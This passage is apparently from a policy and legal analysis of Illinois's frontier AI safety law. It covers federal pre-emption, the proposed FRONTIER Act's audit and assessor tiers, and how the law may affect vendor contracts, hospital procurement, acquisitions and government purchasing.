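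A declaration could also increase a developer's obligations. Suppose a federal rule required companies to report every theft of model weights, including thefts that injure nobody. A developer that had declared it would follow that rule, and then hid such a theft, would violate the Illinois Act even though the Act itself does not require developers to report that kind of theft. It is less clear whether the developer would owe a penalty, because Section 25 penalises a list of specific failures, and breaking a federal standard is not on the list. The Attorney General would have to show that the breach fits one of the listed failures, such as failing to report an incident "as required by Section 15".

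The audit condition is the main obstacle to any designation. A federal review programme that companies join voluntarily does not "require" an audit, so it cannot be designated. The White House accord of September 2026 is ruled out for the same reason, even though the six companies that signed it agreed to hire external auditors.

The Agency's duty to designate a standard begins with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027. Section 17 sets no deadline for doing so, and the Agency presumably cannot designate anything until a federal standard meets the conditions. It must publish any designation on its website, so developers should check there before relying on a federal standard.

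### Executive orders and lawsuits

Pre-emption is when a federal law overrides a state law. It has to come from an act of Congress, or from an agency using authority that Congress gave it, so a president cannot pre-empt a state law just by signing an order.

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore works indirectly. It told the US attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Illinois could lose funds under the order, but its law would stay in force unless a court blocked it.

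A challenger could argue that Illinois is regulating commerce that mostly happens elsewhere, since the big AI companies are in California. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it refused to strike down a California pork law merely because most of its effects fell on farmers in other states. Illinois also has a clear local interest, because many people there use the companies' models.

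Free speech may be a better ground for challenging the Act, because the Act makes companies publish statements about risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech. Illinois could reply that a developer's test results are facts about a product's safety, not opinions on a political controversy. That reply is weaker for the framework, in which a developer must explain its own judgement of which capabilities are dangerous. That court's decisions also do not bind federal courts in Illinois.

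Lawsuits against a state AI law can succeed without a ruling, as they did in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled, and that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is based on notices, on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

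Political pressure has also stopped a state AI bill. In Utah, a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois is less exposed to such pressure because its governor is a Democrat who presented the law as a response to federal inaction.

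On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its theory applies poorly to the Illinois law, because the proposal concerns the accuracy of AI output and the Illinois law does not regulate what a model may output to its users.

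Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trump signed another order shortly before 4 June 2026, setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A developer can take part in a review and still comply with the Illinois Act, so this order gives a court little reason to set the Act aside.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress, unlike the president, can override state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could apply to all three state frontier laws.

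Their next attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), limits pre-emption to three subjects but has no expiry date. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses the same compute threshold as Illinois, then sorts developers by both revenue and spending:

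| Tier | Test, including affiliates | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Framework, annual compliance audit, registration, summaries of internal risks |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

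Illinois treats a supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales and one $200 million training run as a large developer, but the spending test would exempt it. The spending test would cover a lab that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years, even though Illinois does not treat that lab as large. A lab with $5 billion from investors and $20 million in sales would not face the heavier duties under either law.

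Much of the federal bill's second tier comes from Illinois. Its provisions on the auditor's competence, financial independence and pay match the Illinois text almost word for word, as do most of the required contents of the audit report. But the federal auditor would also have a right to speak to staff and inspect systems, while the Illinois text mentions only materials.

The third tier goes well beyond Illinois's law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough. To pass, a model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly big enough to fall in this tier.

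The assessor would work as follows:

1. It reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.
2. The company has 14 days to explain what it has done, or will do, about the assessor's recommendations.
3. The assessor has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The company sends the Under Secretary its own report, including that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

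If the assessor finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. Illinois officials have no comparable power under the Act.

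This kind of assessment would catch a problem that the Illinois audit can miss. An Illinois auditor could give a clean report to Company A, the hypothetical developer whose lax threshold let it release a model that helped novices plan a nerve agent, but a federal assessor would have to say whether that threshold was adequate. The federal bill penalises a company for failing to respond to the assessor's findings, but leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

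The bill also makes licensed assessors almost immune from lawsuits. Someone injured by a model could sue its assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most firms might refuse work that could expose them to claims from a mass-casualty event. But the immunity also gives assessors less reason to be careful, and the threat of losing their licence would have to make up for that.

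### What would be left of the Illinois law?

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The bill doesn't define "new", so Illinois could argue that duties already in its law when Congress acted are not new. The sponsors evidently meant to cover existing laws too, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The summary is not part of the law, but the words "or enforce" also suggest that the clause covers existing laws.

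On that reading, Illinois could no longer require transparency reports, incident reports or the audit. It probably couldn't require registration either, because the auditing category mentions requirements to register as a condition of developing or releasing a model. The whistleblower section would have a good chance of surviving, since a ban on retaliation doesn't regulate developer disclosures, audits or incident reports. Illinois could also argue for keeping the duty to follow a framework, as opposed to the duty to publish one, but it would be hard to enforce without the audit.

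The state would keep some role in enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers for injunctions and up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The penalties would apply to smaller frontier developers, which Illinois exempts. Attorney General Raoul might therefore have stronger powers under the federal law than under Illinois law.

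The pre-emption clause covers state rules on catastrophic risk for "an AI model" of any size, but the bill's own duties apply only above 10^26 operations. As written, the clause could stop Illinois from extending incident reporting to a dangerous model below that threshold, even though no federal duty would cover the model.

The other gap arises because the clause has no delayed start date, but many of the federal duties do. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Illinois could no longer require incident reports as of that day, but the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up the federal channel for receiving them. Large developers would not need a federal framework or auditor until 1 March 2028, two months after the Illinois dates. Congress could close this gap by keeping state duties in force until the matching federal ones begin.

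On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision calls for "floor preemption". Under that approach, the federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect the public more than it does.

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective, and the answer may differ from duty to duty. The July bill makes any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even without an injury. It would therefore probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which may not have been reportable under the definition that Illinois shares with California. So Illinois's incident rules look weaker than the federal ones. The audits are harder to rank. Illinois's covers everything in Section 10, including the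 transparency reports, while the federal compliance audit covers only the framework, but the largest companies would also face the federal assessor. If both audits survived, Section 17 would become useful, because a developer could ask Illinois to accept the federal audit instead of paying for two.

### One national standard or several state laws?

The federal bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The three state laws are still fairly similar, since they share their thresholds and most of their definitions. But New York's law lets officials make rules, so its requirements may diverge from Illinois's, and other states may pass laws that don't exactly match any of the three.

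A stronger reason for a national law is that the federal government can do things a state cannot. It has intelligence agencies that may know who is trying to steal a model, and it could halt a dangerous release nationwide. LawAI, commenting on the June draft, objected to the use of powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company, and called for legislation as soon as possible. The FRONTIER Act would address that objection by giving companies a hearing and making its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

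Defenders of state laws doubt that the federal government will set a strong standard. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and EPIC called the proposal "light on protection". Advocates of stricter rules were more positive about the July bill, but ARI still wanted major revisions (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

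States can also test rules that Congress may later adopt. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. California mandated transparency first, Illinois added an audit, and the FRONTIER Act borrowed the audit within weeks of the governor's signature. A permanent ban on state rules would end this process in the areas where it has been productive.

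On paper, the July bill is stronger than the Illinois law in most respects. It has minimum standards for frameworks, regulators who can read unredacted assessments, and penalties for smaller developers. But it has no whistleblower protections, and its effect would depend heavily on the Commerce Department, which might be slow to license assessors or reluctant to use its powers. A federal floor would keep the state laws in force in case that happened, though a few very rich companies would have to duplicate some work.

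### Could Congress act before 2028?

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will die, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the election will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

Congress is less likely than it was in July to simply override the Illinois audit requirement, because the Democratic co-author of the leading bill now wants to protect stricter state rules. President Trump has pushed for less state regulation and could veto a bill that sets a federal floor and lets states go further. Congress could still compromise during 2027, perhaps after a serious incident.

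Large developers should therefore prepare to meet the Illinois duties on 1 January 2028. Little of that work would be wasted if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would also require a framework and a similar audit. If a company waited for Congress and no federal law came, it would have to find an auditor at short notice, when few are likely to be qualified.

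## How might the law affect vendor contracts and procurement?

The Act places no duty on a business that only buys or uses a frontier model. Greenberg Traurig likewise describes the law as aimed at developers, not typical AI users. The Act also doesn't set the terms of developers' contracts or specify which vendors public bodies must use, so any effect on contracts will come from negotiation between customers and developers. Customers gain most by negotiating for notice of incidents, because much of the other information will be public anyway.

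### What law firms predict

Shumaker, which makes the most detailed forecast, expects AI vendors to revise their service agreements. It advises buyers to require vendors to certify compliance with the law, hand over transparency reports and audit summaries, and report safety incidents within a set time. Buyers would first need to work out which of their suppliers could be frontier developers.

Two law firms have given sensible warnings about vendor liability, but these have little to do with this law. Fisher Phillips urges Illinois businesses to be diligent about their vendors' compliance and warns that contracts can make them liable for privacy problems or other breaches. McDonald Hopkins gives a similar warning and suggests reviewing vendor management and incident plans before January 2027. The Act does not regulate how developers handle personal data, and a leak of customer records is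 not in itself a critical safety incident. A customer's liability for a leak depends on privacy law and on contracts it may already have signed.

Other firms are more cautious. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) leaves open whether the public audit reports will affect vendors and customers that offer tools built with the audited models. MS Law Group, writing before the governor signed the bill, thought the law would matter to most businesses mainly as a signal of how legislators approach AI. Morrison Foerster and Crowell & Moring advise developers and do not predict how the law will affect customers' contracts.

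Those who predict large effects often sell services for dealing with them. Law firms charge for reviewing contracts, and Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, tells its industry readers that compliance infrastructure is "now a product category". Their predictions may still be right, but this financial interest is a reason to check each one against what a buyer would get without the law.

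### What a buyer gets without a clause

| Information | Without a contract clause | What a clause could add |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Public when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, from 2027 | An email when a new one appears |
| Safety framework | Public under Illinois law from 2028, and under California's since 2026 | Early notice of changes |
| Audit report | Summary and redacted copy public, in 2028 at the earliest | An explanation of findings that affect the buyer |
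| Critical safety incidents | No right to know, since reports go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests | Prompt notice |
| A violation of the Act | The Attorney General can sue, but the buyer cannot | A right to cancel or claim damages |

A buyer gains very little by following Shumaker's advice to negotiate for transparency reports and audit summaries, because anyone will be able to download them. Smaller frontier developers have no audits to summarise.

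A compliance certificate gives the customer more protection, because a developer that promises in a contract to obey the Act can be liable to the customer for breaking that promise. The customer would still have to prove a loss, so a right to cancel without a fee may be more useful than a claim for damages. The Attorney General might also investigate a false certificate, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and framework compliance is not limited to public statements. Given these risks, developers may certify only what they believe to be true, or refuse to certify anything.

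The Act's security requirements for unreleased model weights set no minimum standard, because each developer chooses its own approach. Shumaker also says that they set a minimum customers should mirror in their risk assessments, but a customer that uses a model over the internet never holds the weights.

### Notice of incidents

The law requires developers to send their reports and urgent warnings to public authorities, not to customers. Unless its contract requires the developer to notify it, a customer may first learn of an incident from the news.

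An incident clause is useful from 1 January 2027, when developers must start reporting to the state. Shumaker's table wrongly gives 2028 as the start of that duty, so a buyer who relied on it might leave the clause out of a contract signed next year.

The wording matters as much as the deadline. Onit's *Summary of SB 53*, a guide from a legal-software company, recommends contract definitions of an incident that match California's law, which Illinois copied. A customer who did that would rarely hear anything, and might not have heard even of the Hugging Face attack. A customer would do better to ask for notice whenever:

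- someone gains unauthorised access to the systems that serve it;
- the developer loses control of an agent that can reach the customer's computers;
- the developer withdraws or restricts a model for safety reasons.

Developers have fair reasons to resist notifying customers of incidents. A notice to thousands of customers will probably leak, perhaps before engineers have fixed the flaw, and the first account of an incident is often wrong. A workable compromise would let the developer delay the notice until it has a fix, unless the customer needs to act at once, for example by cancelling an agent's passwords.

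Shumaker also advises customers to align their incident plans with the 72-hour and 24-hour windows. Those deadlines apply to the developer, so a customer gains little by copying them. The customer's plan should instead specify who receives notices on weekends, who may switch the software off, and how staff will work without it.

The customer may also be the first to see a model do something dangerous. It can report this through the Agency's public channel, but the state is required to review only developers' reports. The customer should also tell the developer, since that could give the developer enough facts to trigger its 72-hour deadline.

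### Will developers make demands of their customers?

Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (June 2026) predicts pressure in the other direction. It expects that within 12 to 18 months of its publication, developers will use their contracts to ask business customers about their governance documents, risk classifications and incident procedures. Airia sells AI governance software, and the article ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration.

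Airia compares this with the European Union's data protection law, the US health privacy law HIPAA, and SOC 2 security reports. The first two are weak comparisons because those laws require contracts with suppliers that handle personal or medical data, and the Illinois Act has no such rule. SOC 2 is closer because it spread largely through customer demand, although in that case buyers questioned their suppliers, and Airia predicts the reverse.

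A narrower version of the prediction is plausible. If a developer promises in its framework to offer its strongest biology features only to customers it has vetted, it would need contract terms that require those customers to identify their users. From 2028, an auditor would check whether the developer had kept its promise. A company that designs vaccines might face many questions, while a shop with a customer-service chatbot might face none.

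### A hospital that buys through a reseller

Suppose a 40-bed hospital in southern Illinois buys software that drafts discharge summaries. A large frontier developer trained the model, a software company built the product on it, and a reseller sold the product to the hospital under a contract. Only the developer has duties under the Act, and the hospital has no contract with the developer.

| Clause the hospital could ask for | Who can deliver it | Useful from |
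|---|---|---|
| Name the model and its developer, and give notice before changing either | Software company | 2027 |
| Let the hospital test a replacement model before the switch | Software company, if the developer keeps the old model running | 2027 |
| Tell customers about safety incidents | Developer | 2027 |
| Pass on any incident notice within 24 hours | Software company and reseller | 2027 |
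| Let the hospital suspend use and stop paying after a serious incident | Reseller | 2027 |
| Certify compliance with the Act | Developer | 2027 for transparency and incident reports, 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Explain audit findings that affect the product | Developer | The first audit report, in 2028 or 2029 |

The hospital should ask for the model's name first. The name is easy to provide, and the hospital needs it to know which transparency report or audit to read.

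The clause on passing on notices matters because delays add up. Suppose each contract in the chain allows 72 hours, and the developer learns of an incident at noon on Monday 7 June 2027. It must report to the state by noon on Thursday 10 June. If it waits until then to tell the software company, and the software company and the reseller each take their full 72 hours, the reseller hears on Sunday 13 June and the hospital on Wednesday 16 June, nine days after the developer. If the software company and the reseller each had only 24 hours, the hospital would hear by noon on Saturday 12 June.

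Federal health privacy rules already require a vendor that handles patient records for a hospital to report breaches, so the hospital does not need this Act for the privacy problems that Fisher Phillips and McDonald Hopkins mention. The hospital's main question about the product is whether it makes errors such as leaving a penicillin allergy out of a discharge summary, and the Act's documents will not cover that. A developer's risk summary may show that the model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, but the hospital has to test for errors in patient records itself. For that reason, the clause on replacement models may matter more day to day than anything drawn from the Act.

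The hospital may struggle to get several of these clauses. The reseller can safely promise only what it can obtain from the software company, which depends on the developer's terms. If the hospital pays $60,000 a year, none of the three has much reason to change a standard contract for it, and the developer may not know that the hospital exists. The reseller could easily promise to pass on notices, but the developer is much less likely to promise to certify compliance to every hospital at the end of such a chain.

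A small buyer can also buy through a purchasing group that negotiates for many hospitals, or prefer a software company that already names its model publicly. It doesn't need anyone's agreement to keep its old procedure for writing summaries as a backup.

### Buying an AI company

Shumaker expects buyers in deals involving a possible frontier developer to examine whether the company counts as one, how well it has implemented its framework, whether it is ready for an audit, and how it reports incidents. This prediction is more plausible than the one about ordinary contracts, because a buyer about to pay billions of dollars can usually insist on seeing the company's confidential records. These include the incident reports, summaries of internal risks and unredacted audits that the Act keeps from the public.

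An acquisition can also change which duties apply to a lab. Suppose that on 1 March 2028, a retailer with $2 billion in annual sales buys a lab that has $50 million in annual sales and already trains frontier models. The retailer becomes the lab's affiliate, so the lab probably becomes a large frontier developer that day. It would immediately need a published framework and, if it works or offers its models in Illinois, a disclosure statement. Its audit duty would begin on 30 May. The lab could dispute whether the retailer's 2027 revenue counts, but it would be safer to have the documents ready before the deal closes.

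A buyer of the whole company also takes on its record, including any earlier violation that would raise the maximum penalty for the next one. If victims sued over an injury the company never disclosed, the lawsuit could cost far more than the penalties.

### Public-sector purchasing

Carahsoft predicts that state and local agencies will come to expect transparency reports and published frameworks from AI vendors, and that purchasing officers will have to consider them. ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026), a notice from an association of Illinois counties, describes the law more cautiously, as a possible reference point for procurement standards. It suggests that counties ask how vendors document risks, whether an independent party reviews their tools, and how they protect data.

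The Act does not require an agency to ask any of this, nor does it bar the agency from buying from a developer with a bad audit. A purchasing officer can still read the public documents and score bidders on them. That would work best for a direct purchase from a developer such as OpenAI. Many products that a county buys, such as permit software, will come from companies that have no documents of their own under the Act, so the county will face the same problem as the hospital.

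A city can probably ask bidders for an audit report without conflicting with Section 35, which reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, because the city is choosing its own supplier rather than regulating. Refusing to license any business that used an unaudited model would be harder to defend on that ground.

### What has changed so far

California's SB 53 offers an early test because it took effect a year before the Illinois law. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (October 2025) told businesses that use AI to expect stronger safety and security terms and shorter deadlines for incident notices. It is unclear whether AI companies have since changed their customer contracts in this way. Shumaker, Fisher Phillips and McDonald Hopkins made their own predictions after SB 53 had been in force for six months,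 but none cites a revised agreement. A customer can check whether its own vendor's terms have changed by comparing the current version with one from before 2026.

The change in public documents is easier to see. Crowell & Moring reports that on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with all three states' requirements. Customers can read it without negotiating for access.

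Governments have also begun to change how they buy AI, though for other reasons. The clearest example is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases of large language models, and of products built around them, that handle government data. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that do AI work involving government data. The clause overrides a vendor's standard terms where they conflict.

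Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the contractor must also give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The government may suspend use of the model at any time. These terms are close to those Shumaker and Onit want private buyers to seek, but neither Wiley nor Will links them to SB 53 or the Illinois law. The clause's main purpose is to protect government data, not to prevent catastrophes.

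Even the GSA had to bargain over its AI clause. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to its summer draft, according to Will's earlier article, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final version mostly dropped a disputed passage on "unbiased AI principles" and applied the clause to fewer subcontractors, but it kept and broadened the right to suspend use.

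Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* warned that the June draft still made contractors responsible for AI providers with which they might have no contract. A small reseller is unlikely to accept that responsibility for a hospital if a large federal contractor finds it difficult.

Private buyers can still copy parts of the clause. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that they combine notice of a model change, access to the new model and tests they run themselves, as the clause does, without assuming they have the GSA's bargaining power. The hospital's clause on replacement models follows the same idea.

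California has begun a similar effort but has produced less so far. The Office of the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two state departments 120 days from 30 March to recommend certifications for the state's contracting process. That deadline passed on 28 July, and no published recommendations had been found by early December. The order focuses on misuse, privacy and civil rights, so any certifications may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts. DLA Piper (2026) expects that companies seeking state contracts may eventually have to make new attestations and disclosures.
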